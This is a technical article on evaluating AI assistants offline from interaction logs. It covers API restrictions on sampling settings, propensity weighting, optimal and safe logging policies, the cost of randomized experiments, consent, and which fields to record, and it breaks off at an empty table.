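Many companies use a model through its developer's API, the interface through which programs send it requests. Developers have recently removed most control over decoding from these APIs. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform* (2026), a request to Claude Opus 4.7 or 4.8, released in April and May 2026, fails if it sets temperature, top-p or top-k to a non-default value.

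The restriction continues in newer models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells callers to leave out temperature, top-p and top-k. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* gives the limits for the previous version on Amazon's cloud service: temperature must be 1 or unset, top-p must be 0.99 or unset, and top-k is unavailable. Callers therefore can't request greedy decoding from it. A few older models are more flexible. In Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), a note on Claude Sonnet 4.6 covers requests that still use non-default values.

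OpenAI's reasoning models have similar limits and also restrict access to token probabilities. Microsoft, which offers these models through its cloud service, lists temperature, top-p and token probabilities as unsupported in documentation that covers models up to GPT-5.5. EvoLink, which sells access to other developers' models, lists the same three as removed from GPT-6 Astra. Users can't get around this by turning reasoning off, because the lowest reasoning effort in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* is "low".

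Some earlier models returned token probabilities less consistently. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, developers reported that they could get the probability of each emitted token from GPT-5.1 through GPT-5.4, but that asking for the probabilities of alternative tokens often caused a server error. Only the emitted token's probability is needed to calculate a propensity, but an experiment that depends on it could fail whenever the model's developer changes the interface.

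A request can also succeed even when its settings are ignored. OpenRouter passes requests to many developers' models, and its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* warns that the service silently ignores all three sampling settings for Claude Sonnet 5. A company that logs its requested temperature of 0.5 would then be recording a setting that had no effect.

A lab can still record propensities for its own models. Its software computes the adjusted probability of each token before drawing one, so it can store that number, including for the hidden thinking. A different inference program may calculate a slightly different probability for the same token. A caller can't reconstruct the missing numbers from the visible text. Anthropic encrypts Claude's thinking, and Microsoft notes that OpenAI's reasoning tokens do not appear in the response.

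The newest Claude models use chance in decoding, but they no longer rely on ordinary random numbers. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that a secret key and the few preceding words now settle each choice instead, which leaves a pattern that Anthropic can later detect with the key. For evaluation, this is much like assigning users to groups by hash. The model's probabilities can still serve as propensities, since the key is unrelated to whether a response will help. But the same few words lead to the same random number each time, so a thousand records that contain the same phrase may share a single draw and provide less independent evidence than their number suggests.

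### Steps that stay fixed when tokens are random

Sampling tokens does not randomize the rest of the system. A router may send every long question to the same model. A search program may always retrieve the ten highest-scoring documents, and every conversation may begin with the same system prompt. Each of these steps has a propensity of 1 for what it did and 0 for everything else, at any sampling temperature.

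A step made without chance is harmless as long as the target policy leaves it unchanged, because the step then cancels out of the weight, as the rest of the search engine did in Bing's experiment. But if a router sent every hard task to one model, sampling tokens can't make up for it. Retrieval can cause the same problem less obviously. If the old system never found a certain document, the old model was very unlikely to write an answer that quoted it, so the log contains almost no evidence about a system that would find it.

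The developer sets some fixed steps that callers can easily overlook. Claude Fable 5.2 has safety classifiers that decline certain requests. If the caller has turned on automatic fallback, Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Opus 5 may answer instead. The default reasoning effort is high for Fable 5.2 but medium for Claude Opus 5.5, so a company that switches between them without setting the level changes both the model and the reasoning effort.

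A model can also change while its name stays the same. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists updates in May, June and August 2026 to the model behind "chat-latest". Records with that name come from several logging policies, and comparing them across the updates has the same problem as replacing A with B on a fixed date.

### Why accidental variation doesn't help

Greedy decoding doesn't always give the same response twice. Anthropic has told developers that a temperature of 0 never guaranteed identical outputs, according to *Opus 4.7 Breaking Changes, Bedrock GA & Vision Guide* (2026).

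Rounding is one reason greedy decoding can give different responses to the same prompt. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the last digit. In standard double-precision arithmetic, adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 from left to right gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding the last two first gives 0.6. A busy server may group its calculations differently from a quiet one, which can change the order of the additions. When two tokens are almost tied, a difference this small can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the response may then differ too.

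Accidental variation in greedy decoding is a poor substitute for deliberate randomization because nobody knows its probabilities. An engineer could estimate them by running the same context 1,000 times, but the servers would no longer be under the same load as when the user asked. An alternative that appeared once could also easily have a true probability several times higher or lower than 1 in 1,000. Load can be a confounder too. If servers are busiest during office hours, when people bring harder tasks, the accidental variants would be more common among those tasks. And because the variation arises only at near-ties, most of what a different model would write still has a propensity of 0.

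### Sampling on a small share of traffic

The simplest way to restore overlap is to sample tokens for some requests. This is most useful when a short piece of text decides the outcome, such as the name of the tool an assistant will call. Suppose the model gives three tools the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the tools succeed 70%, 60% and 40% of the time. Greedy decoding always picks the first tool, so it succeeds on 70% of requests.

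The company now samples at a temperature of 1 for 5% of 100,000 requests. The success rate for those 5,000 requests falls to 64%, so 300 more users get a failed answer, or 0.3% of all users. In return, the log gains about 1,500 records of the second tool and 500 of the third, all with known propensities. With top-k 2, the success rate would fall only to 66.7%, causing about 167 extra failures, but the log would have no records of the third tool.

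The company can decode everything after the tool's name greedily. The later tokens then have a propensity of 1, and the propensity of the whole response is the probability of choosing that tool. This avoids most of the trouble with long responses, whose weights can become useless even when every token has a known propensity.

If a system already samples its responses, recording the probabilities doesn't lower their quality. If it doesn't, any loss in quality from switching to sampling depends on the model and the task, and a small live test can measure it. Google DeepMind ran a similar test of the watermarking method that Anthropic later adopted. According to Anthropic, DeepMind served watermarked text to some Gemini users and found no statistically significant difference in ratings. However, that test changed only the source of the randomness, so it doesn't show how switching from greedy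 decoding to sampling would affect quality.

### Randomizing a larger choice, or regenerating

A company can leave decoding unchanged and randomize a higher-level choice, such as the answer style or the reasoning effort. This also works for callers who can't see token probabilities. If a caller chooses between medium and high effort at random with equal probability, each has a propensity of 0.5. The same model then generates the text under both the logging policy and the target policy, so the unknown token probabilities cancel out.

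The loss in overall quality is the difference in quality between the options, multiplied by the share of traffic that gets the worse one. If medium effort succeeds two percentage points less often than the better option and 10% of requests receive it, overall success falls by 0.2 points. The log then shows how the current model performs at each effort level, but not how a new model would.

API rules also affect how often a caller can make such a draw. Claude Fable 5.2 rejects a request that includes its earlier thinking if the system prompt or tools that preceded that thinking have changed. Moving a conversation from Fable 5.2 to another model removes the thinking. Callers who randomize prompts or models should therefore usually draw once per conversation. Effort is more flexible because Anthropic is testing a feature that lets callers change it between messages.

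Regeneration doesn't require overlap, so it works even with a fully greedy log. It doesn't worsen the answers users get, because they never see the new responses. However, the company has to pay for the computing and can't observe how users react to the new responses.

| Remedy | Cost in answer quality | What it recovers | What it still lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample whole responses on a small share of traffic | Any loss from sampling, on that share | User outcomes for many different responses | Usable weights for most long responses |
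| Sample one short decision, then decode greedily | The loss from less suitable decisions | User outcomes for each decision | Outcomes for other wordings |
| Randomize style, effort or another larger choice | The gap between the options | The effect of that choice with the current model | Outcomes for a new model's text |
| Regenerate | None for users | The new model's own responses | Real users' reactions to them |

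For a company that decodes greedily and mostly produces long answers, sampling whole responses is the least attractive of these options because it puts answer quality at risk and produces weights that are rarely usable. Randomizing one larger choice, such as whether to give a short or a long answer, is safer, and the resulting log can also help check the judge used in regeneration. If users succeeded more often with short answers than with long ones, the judge should show the same difference when it scores the same logged responses. If it doesn't, the company has a reason to distrust the judge's scores for the new model.

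## How much to randomize and what it costs

A company that randomizes answer length has to decide how often to give each length and how much of its traffic to randomize. Douglas and colleagues study the first decision by looking for the logging policy that minimizes the error of an inverse propensity weighting estimate when each outcome is a success (1) or a failure (0).

### The best probabilities for a known target

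An estimate's expected squared error is its squared bias plus its variance. Let $p(x)$ be the share of records with context $x$, and $\mu(a,x)$ the success rate of choice $a$ in that context. Then

$$\text{bias} = -\sum_x p(x)\sum_{a:\,\pi_0(a\mid x)=0}\pi(a\mid x)\,\mu(a,x)$$

$$\text{variance} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_x p(x)\left[\sum_{a}\frac{\pi(a\mid x)^2\,\mu(a,x)}{\pi_0(a\mid x)}-\Big(\sum_{a}\pi(a\mid x)\,\mu(a,x)\Big)^2\right]$$

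where the sums in the variance cover only choices with a positive propensity. The variance leaves out the luck of which contexts arrive, because the logging policy can't affect that.

Bias comes from missing overlap, and more data doesn't reduce it. In the log with only long answers, the formula gives a bias of −0.9 × 0.7 = −0.63, which is the estimate of 0.05 minus the true value of 0.68.

To keep the variance low, the logging policy must give enough probability to whatever the target often does. It should also favor choices that often succeed, because only successes add their weight to the sum, but these may not be the choices the target prefers. Douglas and colleagues call this the reward–coverage tradeoff.

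Within one context, each choice adds $\pi^2\mu/\pi_0$ to the variance. Giving it slightly more probability reduces that term at a rate of $\pi^2\mu/\pi_0^2$, and the total is smallest when this rate is equal for all choices. The best logging policy is therefore

$$\pi_0^*(a\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi(a\mid x)\sqrt{\mu(a,x)}$$

*Variance-Optimal Augmentation Logging for Counterfactual Evaluation in Contextual Bandits* (Tucker and Joachims, 2022) gives the same rule. *Safe Exploration for Efficient Policy Evaluation and Comparison* (Wan, Kveton and Song, 2022) states it without the square root. For 0-or-1 outcomes, that version would make the log exactly as precise as running the target.

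Douglas and colleagues illustrate the tradeoff with two choices, which succeed 90% and 10% of the time. If the target policy makes the first choice 90% of the time, the logging policy should make it about 96% of the time. If the target policy makes the first choice 10% of the time, the weights for the two choices are 0.1 × √0.9 ≈ 0.095 and 0.9 × √0.1 ≈ 0.285, so the logging policy should make the first choice 25% of the time.

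The best policy also depends on what the company knows. The table applies their results to the same example. The last two columns show how many records each policy needs to match 1,000 records from a policy designed with full knowledge.

| What the company knows | Best logging policy | Probability of the first choice | Records needed, 90% target | Records needed, 10% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
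| Nothing | Uniform | 0.50 | 7,060 | 1,320 |
| Success rates only | Proportional to $\mu/(c+\mu^2)$, with $c$ set so that the probabilities add up to 1 | 0.75 | 2,720 | 2,720 |
| Target only | The target itself | 0.90 or 0.10 | 1,320 | 1,320 |
| Both | Proportional to $\pi\sqrt{\mu}$ | 0.96 or 0.25 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Success rates, and that the two targets are equally likely | As above, with the root mean square of the targets' probabilities in place of $\pi$ | 0.75 | 2,720 | 2,720 |

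The first three policies minimize the worst possible error given what the company doesn't know. A company that logs for one of these targets and then has to evaluate the other needs about 20,000 records, far more than if it had allowed for uncertainty about the target.

Logging with a different policy can give a more precise evaluation of a target than running the target itself. The first target needs 1,320 records here when it is run directly, and it succeeds 82% of the time, while its best logging policy succeeds 87% of the time. Douglas and colleagues prove that the best logging policy never does worse than the target on either precision or success. If the target always makes the same choice in a given context, the best logging policy is the target itself, so there is no advantage.

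These gains are an upper limit because they assume the company knows every success rate exactly, in which case it could calculate the target's value without a log. They also depend on the estimator. If the company counted failures instead of successes, the best logging probability for the choice the target makes 90% of the time would be 0.75 instead of 0.96, although the two measures contain the same information. A doubly robust estimator with accurate predictions avoids this problem because it weights only the prediction errors. Its best logging policy makes each choice in proportion to the target's probability times the standard deviation of the outcome. Both choices here have a standard deviation of 0.3, so the best logging policy is the target itself. Douglas and colleagues leave such estimators to future work.

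### Working from imperfect predictions

Companies usually have only predictions of success rates, but even rough ones can help. Douglas and colleagues simulated a system with 10,000 choices and a target policy that picks evenly among the ten best. They compared a logging policy that picked uniformly from all 10,000 with a personalized one that picked evenly among the ten choices with the highest noisy predictions. Estimates from 1,000 personalized records were as accurate as estimates from 100,000 uniform ones.

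The uniform log does badly because only about one record in 1,000 contains a choice that the target would make, and each of these records has a weight of 1,000. In a log of 1,000 records, the estimate is therefore 0 if none of these records is a success and 1 if exactly one is. With the simulation's settings, the true value is about 0.095, and roughly 91% of such logs would give an estimate of 0.

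However, the personalized policy never tried the other 9,990 choices. If its predictions missed some of the target's ten choices, the estimate from its log would be too low, no matter how many records it collected. A target with different preferences might share no choices with the log.

Douglas and colleagues therefore also test simpler "soft-greedy" policies, which favor choices with a high predicted success rate $\hat\mu$ to an adjustable degree. *Top-k* picks with equal probability among the $k$ choices with the highest $\hat\mu$. *Softmax* picks each choice with probability proportional to $e^{\alpha\hat\mu}$, and a *power-normalized* policy makes the probability proportional to $\hat\mu^d$. The table applies these policies to three tools with accurate predictions of 70%, 60% and 40%.

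| Logging policy | First tool | Second tool | Third tool | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 56.7% |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 65.0% |
| Softmax, α = 5 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.12 | 63.0% |
| Power-normalized, d = 3 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 63.5% |

In a simulation with 1,000 records and a target that used 200 choices, the best top-k policy had a typical error of 0.006, compared with 0.007 for the best power-normalized policy and 0.044 for the best softmax policy. The best $k$ was 181 with 1,000 records and 249 with 100,000, so Douglas and colleagues suggest starting with $k$ near the number of choices the target uses. If the target is unknown, they recommend a moderately soft policy over a fully greedy one.

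In a small log, top-k can do well despite its missing overlap because leaving out a rare choice may reduce variance more than it increases bias. Including a choice is sure to help if its propensity exceeds $1/(\mu(a,x)(n\,p(x)+1))$. For a context with 100 records ($n\,p(x)=100$) and a choice that succeeds half the time ($\mu(a,x)=0.5$), the threshold is about 2%.

Noisy predictions can also mislead the designer into avoiding good choices. Douglas and colleagues recommend pulling each prediction toward the average for its context:

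$$\tilde\mu = (1-w)\,\hat\mu + w\,\bar\mu, \qquad w \approx 1-\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\hat\mu,r)}{\operatorname{Var}(\hat\mu)}$$

The company can calculate $w$ from older records that it didn't use to train the predictor. If $w$ is 0.5 and the average is 0.5, predictions of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.7 and 0.3. At every noise level tested in simulations, this kept the estimate more precise than running the target did.

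### When the target does not exist yet

An AI lab usually starts logging before it has trained the model it will want to evaluate, but for a coarse choice such as answer length, it can list plausible targets. Suppose the next model might give short answers 10%, 50% or 90% of the time, with equal probability. If short answers succeed 70% of the time and long ones 50%, the root-mean-square rule sets the share of short answers at about 54%. Tucker and Joachims take a more cautious approach to several targets, using the highest probability that any target gives to each choice.

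Both methods still assume that the new model's short answers will succeed as often as the old model's.

The lab can also wait until it knows more about the new model and then collect a small additional batch. Tucker and Joachims choose this batch to fill the gaps in an existing log. They pool the old and new records and divide the target's probability by the average propensity across both:

$$w_i = \frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{(1-\alpha)\,\pi_{\text{old}}(a_i\mid x_i)+\alpha\,\pi_{\text{new}}(a_i\mid x_i)}$$

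where $\alpha$ is the new batch's share of the records. The original example had 1,000 records, 20% of them short answers, and a target that gives short answers 90% of the time. Adding 200 records with the same mix reduces the standard error from 0.049 to about 0.045. Adding 200 short answers reduces it to about 0.03.

Tucker and Joachims tested the method on Yahoo's news data with 900 old records and 100 new ones. Estimates generally varied much less when the new records were collected with their method than with the target policy or by uniform random choice. This advantage disappeared when the old records had been collected by uniform random choice. It also disappeared when the target policy almost always made the same choice and differed greatly from the old policy.

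### The price of a randomized share

Suppose an assistant has 10 million conversations a day, about 60% of which succeed. The company randomizes 1% of them evenly between two systems, so each system gets 50,000. The 95% margin of error for the difference in success rates is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{2\times0.6\times0.4}{50{,}000}}\approx 0.006$$

or about 0.6 percentage points. If one system is five points worse, about 2,500 more conversations fail each day than if everyone had the better one. That is small compared with the 4 million that fail anyway, but the users concerned bear the whole cost.

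| Share randomized | Conversations per system per day | 95% margin | Extra failures per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5,000 | 1.9 points | 250 |
| 1% | 50,000 | 0.6 points | 2,500 |
| 10% | 500,000 | 0.2 points | 25,000 |

Randomizing ten times as much traffic causes ten times as many extra failures but makes the margin of error only about three times smaller. Running the 1% experiment for ten days gives as many records as running the 10% experiment for one day. The longer run also covers different weekdays and gives the company time to stop if something goes wrong.

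If the better system already serves everyone else, the company can randomly assign 0.5% of all conversations to the worse system and use the remaining 99.5% as the comparison group. The margin falls to about 0.4 points, and the number of extra failures stays the same.

A log for evaluating future policies needs more records than these margins suggest. If the weights reduce the effective sample size to a quarter, the margin doubles. Interleaving can reduce the traffic needed to compare two existing systems.

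### Limiting the loss in advance

For companies that want a guarantee before they begin, *Safe Data Collection for Offline and Online Policy Learning* (Zhu and Kveton, 2021) requires the logging policy to achieve at least a fixed share of the production system's average outcome. If nobody knows the success rates, the logging policy must give each choice at least that share of its probability in production, because that choice might be the only one that works.

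In Zhu and Kveton's example, a production system makes three choices with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and the required share is 80%. Mixing in as much uniform choice as this requirement allows gives 0.205, 0.315 and 0.48. Zhu and Kveton instead cut every production probability by a fifth and divide the freed 0.2 between the two least likely choices to make them equal, which gives 0.26, 0.26 and 0.48. Both policies meet the requirement, but the largest inverse propensity is 4.9 with uniform mixing and 3.8 with their method. Their bound on the estimation error is proportional to this number and holds for all target policies at once, so the method suits a lab that doesn't yet know which policy it will evaluate.

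A guarantee that must hold however badly a new model performs is very cautious. If the current model succeeds 60% of the time and the company wants to guarantee an overall success rate of at least 59.7%, it can give the new model only 0.5% of traffic, because that model might always fail. If earlier tests show that the new model succeeds at least half the time, the same guarantee allows 3%.

Wan and colleagues set a similar limit but assume that the company already knows the target policy and wants to compare it with production. They explore each choice in proportion to the size of the difference between its probabilities under the two policies. Suppose production uses three choices with probabilities 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5, and the target uses 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. The third choice has the same probability under both, so recording it doesn't help measure the difference between the policies. Without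 a safety limit, all the records should therefore go to the first two choices. By their measure of variance, this design needs half as many records as an even A/B test analyzed with the same kind of weights.

In simulations, their method had lower error than either Zhu and Kveton's design or a simple mixture of production and target. An A/B test was slightly more precise when the permitted loss was very small, but it often lost more than was permitted. Their method suits decisions such as whether to release a new router, because the company can concentrate on requests that the old and new routers would treat differently.

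Neither design accounts for the effect of one turn on the next. *SaVeR* (2024) extends safe data collection to sequences of decisions and updates the logging policy as results arrive.

### What recommender companies have measured

In recommendation systems, the measured loss in engagement from exploration is often small. *Online Matching* (2023) reports an experiment that used at most 2% of traffic to try out new videos. Satisfied engagement fell by 0.16% in a group with 1% of traffic and by 0.19% in a group with 2%. Across the whole service, those losses are about 0.002% and 0.004%.

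Exploration may benefit users other than those who see the exploratory content. *PIE* (2023) found that showing people more uncertain videos reduced their engagement by 0.53%. Engagement rose by 0.28% in a separate group that saw none of these videos but used a recommender trained on the resulting data. An A/B test that only compares people who see exploratory content with people who don't can miss this gain.

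Su, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, looked for longer-term benefits of exploration on a short-video platform. In an ordinary A/B test, both groups share one catalog, so videos that become popular through exploration in one group are also available to the other. To prevent this, the researchers split the videos as well as the users. Over three months, about 50% more videos passed high popularity thresholds with exploration than without it.

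Researchers removed random parts of a video catalog for four weeks to test whether a larger catalog helps users. The number of satisfied daily users fell, and the loss grew over time. This is indirect evidence for exploration, because removing videos at random is not the reverse of discovering new ones, and the researchers note that the benefit of a larger catalog may level off. In a more direct test, they ran an exploratory ranking system on 0.3% of traffic for six weeks, and the number of satisfied daily users increased.

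Splitting a catalog can also reduce viewing by itself. *The Price of Isolation* (2026) describes a test in which every group had the same recommendation policy but some had fewer creators. Users limited to 10% of creators had 19% fewer completed views of new or little-known stories than users with access to 70%.

The catalog benefits probably don't apply to an assistant, which has no catalog of videos to find an audience for. The gain from better data is more relevant. Netflix's *Beyond Raw Engagement* (2026) proposes adding an exploration module to a recommender mainly for measurement, so that analysts can separate a title's quality from the effect of the system that promoted it.

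### Harms that an average hides, and consent

A system that is five points worse on average may be equally good for 90% of requests and 50 points worse for the other 10%. Safe logging policies don't necessarily prevent this. When Zhu and Kveton use prior information about success rates, they allow some contexts to fall below the limit if others make up for it. A company that wants to protect each group of users needs a separate limit for each one.

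Small groups are also harder to monitor. If speakers of one language account for 2% of conversations, each system in the 1% experiment gets only 1,000 of their conversations a day, and the margin for that group is 4.3 points. Rare but serious harms are even harder to monitor. If reviewers check all 50,000 of a system's conversations and find no dangerous medical advice, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 50,000, with 95% confidence, which would be 600 cases a day at full scale. The company therefore needs to test for such harms before it exposes users to the system.

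The paper that introduced the Yahoo data did not say that users had opted in. In discussing consent, Tucker and Joachims consider harm unlikely because the system chose among articles that people had already selected for the page. That argument also applies to a random choice between short and long answers to a routine question, but it is much weaker for an untested model that answers questions about medication, because users may not be able to recognize a worse answer.

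For riskier experiments, the company can ask for volunteers. The propensities remain correct, but the results then apply to volunteers, who may be more experienced than other users or have different tasks. Letting people opt out of ordinary experiments has a similar but smaller effect if few people opt out.

### When to stop

An experiment can end early if one system is clearly worse, but frequent checks increase the risk of a false alarm. Suppose the company checks the 1% experiment every hour for a week, or 168 times. To keep the total risk of a false alarm below 5%, it can stop only if the difference exceeds about 3.6 standard errors, instead of the usual 1.96. If one system really is five points worse, there is about an 85% chance that the difference exceeds this limit at the two-hour check. By then, about 200 extra conversations will have failed, compared with 17,500 over the full week.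 Stopping this early is possible only for outcomes that arrive quickly, which excludes measures such as whether users return the next week.

After each phase, Zhu and Kveton's SafePE algorithm drops any choice whose estimated success rate is too far below the best. The permitted gap starts at 100 percentage points and halves each phase, so the algorithm would usually take six phases to drop a choice that is five points worse than the best. The probabilities stay fixed within each phase, so the company needs to change the logging policy only a few times.

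Stopping rules make the log harder to interpret. Zhu and Kveton warn that adaptive experiments collect few records of poor choices and that simple averages of their data can be biased. A company that stops a trial when a system looks bad will sometimes be reacting to bad luck, and the system will then look worse in the log than it was. Evaluators can correct for this only if they know the stopping rule and the propensities before and after each change.

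## What to record for each interaction

Random choices help later evaluators only if the log records them, along with everything else that influenced the response. The table shows one complete record from an accounting assistant. A user asked which invoices were still unpaid, and the assistant searched the company's files and answered. Before each answer, the system randomly picks an instruction to write briefly or at length. The record covers the request that produced the answer, and the earlier request, in which the assistant called the search tool, has a similar record.

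| Field | Example | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | Conversation 118, turn 3, request 2, attempt 1 | Links later outcomes to this response |
| Time of the choice | 1 December 2026, 09:14:07 UTC | Separates periods with different policies |
| Exact input | All 6,210 tokens, including the system prompt, saved memories, earlier turns and files | A new model must start from the same context |
| Tool results | All 40 invoices, and the ten-line summary that the model received | A new model may be able to use the full list |
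| Model version | Dated name and a checksum of the weights | One name can cover several models |
| Prompt and tool versions | Hashes of the prompt template and tool definitions | Reveals changes that nobody announced |
| Serving setup | Server pool, software version, numerical precision, number of GPUs | Affects token probabilities and exposes routing errors |
| Logging policy | Version 14 of the length policy | Identifies the rule behind the propensities |
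| Options and propensities | Short 0.2, long 0.8 | Supplies the weights and allows checks |
| Choice drawn | Short | The only part that chance decided |
| Choice delivered | Short, no override | Exposes filters and fallbacks |
| Seed of the draw | "length-test", conversation 118, turn 3 | Lets an engineer repeat the draw |
| Decoding settings | Temperature 1, top-p 0.99, limit of 2,000 tokens, seed 8812 | Defines each token's propensity |
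| Output | 64 tokens as generated, and the text on the user's screen | Later software may have edited the response |
| Token log-probabilities | 64 values after all adjustments, with a sum of −21.4 | Gives the propensity of the whole response |
| Outcomes | Copied the answer at 09:14:40; no rating; no repeated question by 10:14 | Measures success, with the time of each event |
| Rating request | 5% chance of a request; none sent | Separates invited ratings from volunteered ones |
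| Chance of keeping the record | 1 | Corrects for records that the company discards |
| Permitted uses | Evaluation but not training; delete by 1 March 2027 | Keeps later uses within what the user agreed to |

### Storing what the model received

Many logs store the full response but only a rough version of the input. *Counterfactual Logging*, a post on the engineering blog tianpan.co, describes a team that runs last month's requests through a new model and gets absurd results wherever the old model had used a tool. The log contains only a one-line summary of each tool's result, so the new model has far less information than the old one had.

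The post recommends storing the complete prompt instead of a template and the values that filled it, because the template or the code may change before anyone tries to rebuild the prompt. It recommends recording decoding settings that the software applied by default for the same reason. According to the post, such a log takes up about ten times as much space as one with outputs alone. But system prompts, tool definitions and documents recur constantly, so a company can store each one once and refer to it by its hash.

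Logging a reference to data is less safe when the database can change. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes the Decision Service, a Microsoft system whose uses included choosing news stories for the MSN home page. Separate programs could update a reader's browsing history at any time, so a history looked up later might differ from the one used to choose the story.

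The log should also identify the servers that handled the request. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* reports that in August 2025, a routing error sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. The error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. Later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same wrong servers, so some users had much worse results than others. If a log recorded only the model's name, evaluators could not separate these responses from normal ones.

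### Writing the propensity at the moment of choice

In the Decision Service, the software that makes the random draw immediately sends the context, the choice and its probability to the log under a unique key. The outcome arrives later with the same key. Calculating the probability afterwards could use the wrong model, because MSN's servers received a new one every five minutes.

Agarwal and colleagues measured the effect of several logging faults they had met in practice. They took a day of MSN data, introduced one fault at a time into a random 80% of it, and used that part to train a new policy and estimate its performance. They then estimated the same policy's performance on the remaining 20%, which had no faults. With a correct log, the two estimates always agreed to within 5%.

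| Fault | How the researchers imitated it | Factor between the two estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Choice stored as part of the context | Added a field that marked the chosen article | 8.7 |
| Overrides logged with the original probability | Overrode 10% of choices | 3.0 |
| Missing context | Removed users' demographic data | 2.4 |
| Some outcomes released early | Moved clicks on two popular articles ahead of the rest | 1.3 |
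| Outdated context | Reset 20% of browsing histories | 1.2 |

The context field must contain only information that existed before the system sampled its action. Including later information is very harmful because a policy trained on the log learns to rely on information it won't have when it chooses.

Overrides can badly distort an evaluation because they may give a large weight to a choice that wasn't random. MSN chose an article uniformly at random 33% of the time. With 20 candidates, an article that the current policy doesn't favor has a propensity of 0.33 / 20, or about 0.017. If editors force that article onto a page and the log still records a propensity of 0.017, an evaluation will count that page as about 60 pages.

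### When a filter overrides the choice

Suppose an assistant randomly draws an instruction to give a short answer, with probability 0.2, or a long one, with probability 0.8. Of 1,000 questions, 400 are about medication. For these, a filter changes every short-answer instruction to a long-answer one so that the answer has room for warnings.

| Question | Length drawn | Length delivered | Records | Successes |
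|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Short | Short | 120 | 96 |
| Ordinary | Long | Long | 480 | 240 |
| Medication | Short | Long | 80 | 32 |
| Medication | Long | Long | 320 | 128 |

The target policy always draws a short answer and keeps the filter. It would succeed on 80% of the 600 ordinary questions and 40% of the 400 medication questions, so its true value is 0.64.

If the log records only the delivered length and the original probability of that length, an evaluator finds 120 short answers, 96 of them successful, each with a weight of 5. Inverse propensity weighting then gives 96 × 5 / 1,000 = 0.48. The self-normalized estimate is 0.80, which is the success rate on ordinary questions alone.

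The evaluator can get the right answer by weighting each record according to the length that the system drew. It drew "short" 200 times, and 128 of those answers succeeded, so the estimate is 128 × 5 / 1,000 = 0.64. The evaluator can also use the delivered length with its true propensity, which is 1 for long answers about medication. The 160 successes on those questions then count once each, and the 96 successful short answers to other questions count five times each, so the estimate is again (160 + 96 × 5) / 1,000 = 0.64. The second method is more precise because it uses all 400 medication records, but it requires knowing exactly when the filter acts. Neither method can evaluate a policy without the filter, because no user received a short answer about medication.

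Filters that read a draft response are harder to correct for. If a filter replaces half of all short drafts with long answers, propensities of 0.2 for short and 0.8 for long become 0.1 and 0.9. The rejection rate usually varies by question and nobody knows it precisely, but weighting the original draw doesn't require it.

Retries change the probabilities too. Suppose long answers time out a quarter of the time, and the system randomly picks a length again after each timeout. Short answers then make up 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.6) = 25% of deliveries instead of 20%. If a format check rejects 20% of sampled responses to a prompt and the system tries again until one passes, each accepted response is 1.25 times as likely as its token probabilities imply. The log should therefore include every attempt, even those that users never saw.

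A response cache gives a stored answer to anyone who asks the same question. If the system randomly chose a short answer for the first user, the next 500 users may get that same answer. The log then contains 501 records but only one random choice, so each record should refer to the original choice. Prompt caches don't cause this problem, because they save only calculations on the input and the model still generates a new response.

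The software that samples tokens is sometimes faulty. Anthropic's postmortem also describes a compiler bug that could remove the most probable token from consideration. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, losing the first raises the second's true propensity from 0.3 to 0.75. A correct log would need the probabilities that the sampler actually used.

A company that runs several policies at once also has to record which one made each choice. *Lessons on off-policy methods from a notification component of a chatbot* (Rome, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes a customer service chatbot at the cable company Comcast that could offer help with the internet, help with television or nothing. Comcast split its traffic among a uniformly random policy, a less random exploratory policy and the production model.

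Suppose 10% of traffic goes to a random policy that picks each of the three options a third of the time, and the rest goes to a policy that never offers television help. The overall propensity of television help is then 0.1 / 3, or about 0.033. An evaluator who pools all the records but uses a propensity of one third will estimate a tenth of the correct value.

### Why recomputed token probabilities differ

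A company that didn't store token probabilities can calculate them by running the old model over the logged text. The results will usually differ slightly from those at serving time, even with identical weights, because of the same rounding differences that can change a greedy response. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) explain in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* that these rounding differences depend on server load, how many GPUs share the model, which GPUs they are and how the software implements each operation. In their tests of the open-weight model Qwen3-8B, changing only the number of GPUs shifted its accuracy on competition mathematics problems by over 4%. A stored seed therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone can reproduce a response, so the log needs the output as well.

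Most measurements of these differences come from reinforcement learning, in which one program generates responses and another recalculates their probabilities in order to update the model. If $q_t$ is the probability of token $t$ when the first program generated it and $p_t$ is the recalculated probability, the average gap over $N$ tokens is

$$d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\left(\ln q_t - \ln p_t\right)$$

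in units called nats. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Training-Inference Mismatch Can On-Policy Distillation Tolerate?*, report a gap of 0.0008 nats per token for an unmodified copy of vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. Over 1,000 tokens, this adds up to 0.8 nats, so the true propensity of a response is typically about $e^{0.8}$, or 2.2, times the recomputed one.

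The gap also depends on the model and the numerical precision. The table adds measurements from *End-to-End MXFP8 Reinforcement Learning on Blackwell* (Zhang, 2026), all taken before training changed the weights. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its components, called experts, for each token. The key-value cache stores results computed from earlier tokens.

| Setup | Gap per token | Total over 1,000 tokens | Typical factor |
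|---|---|---|---|
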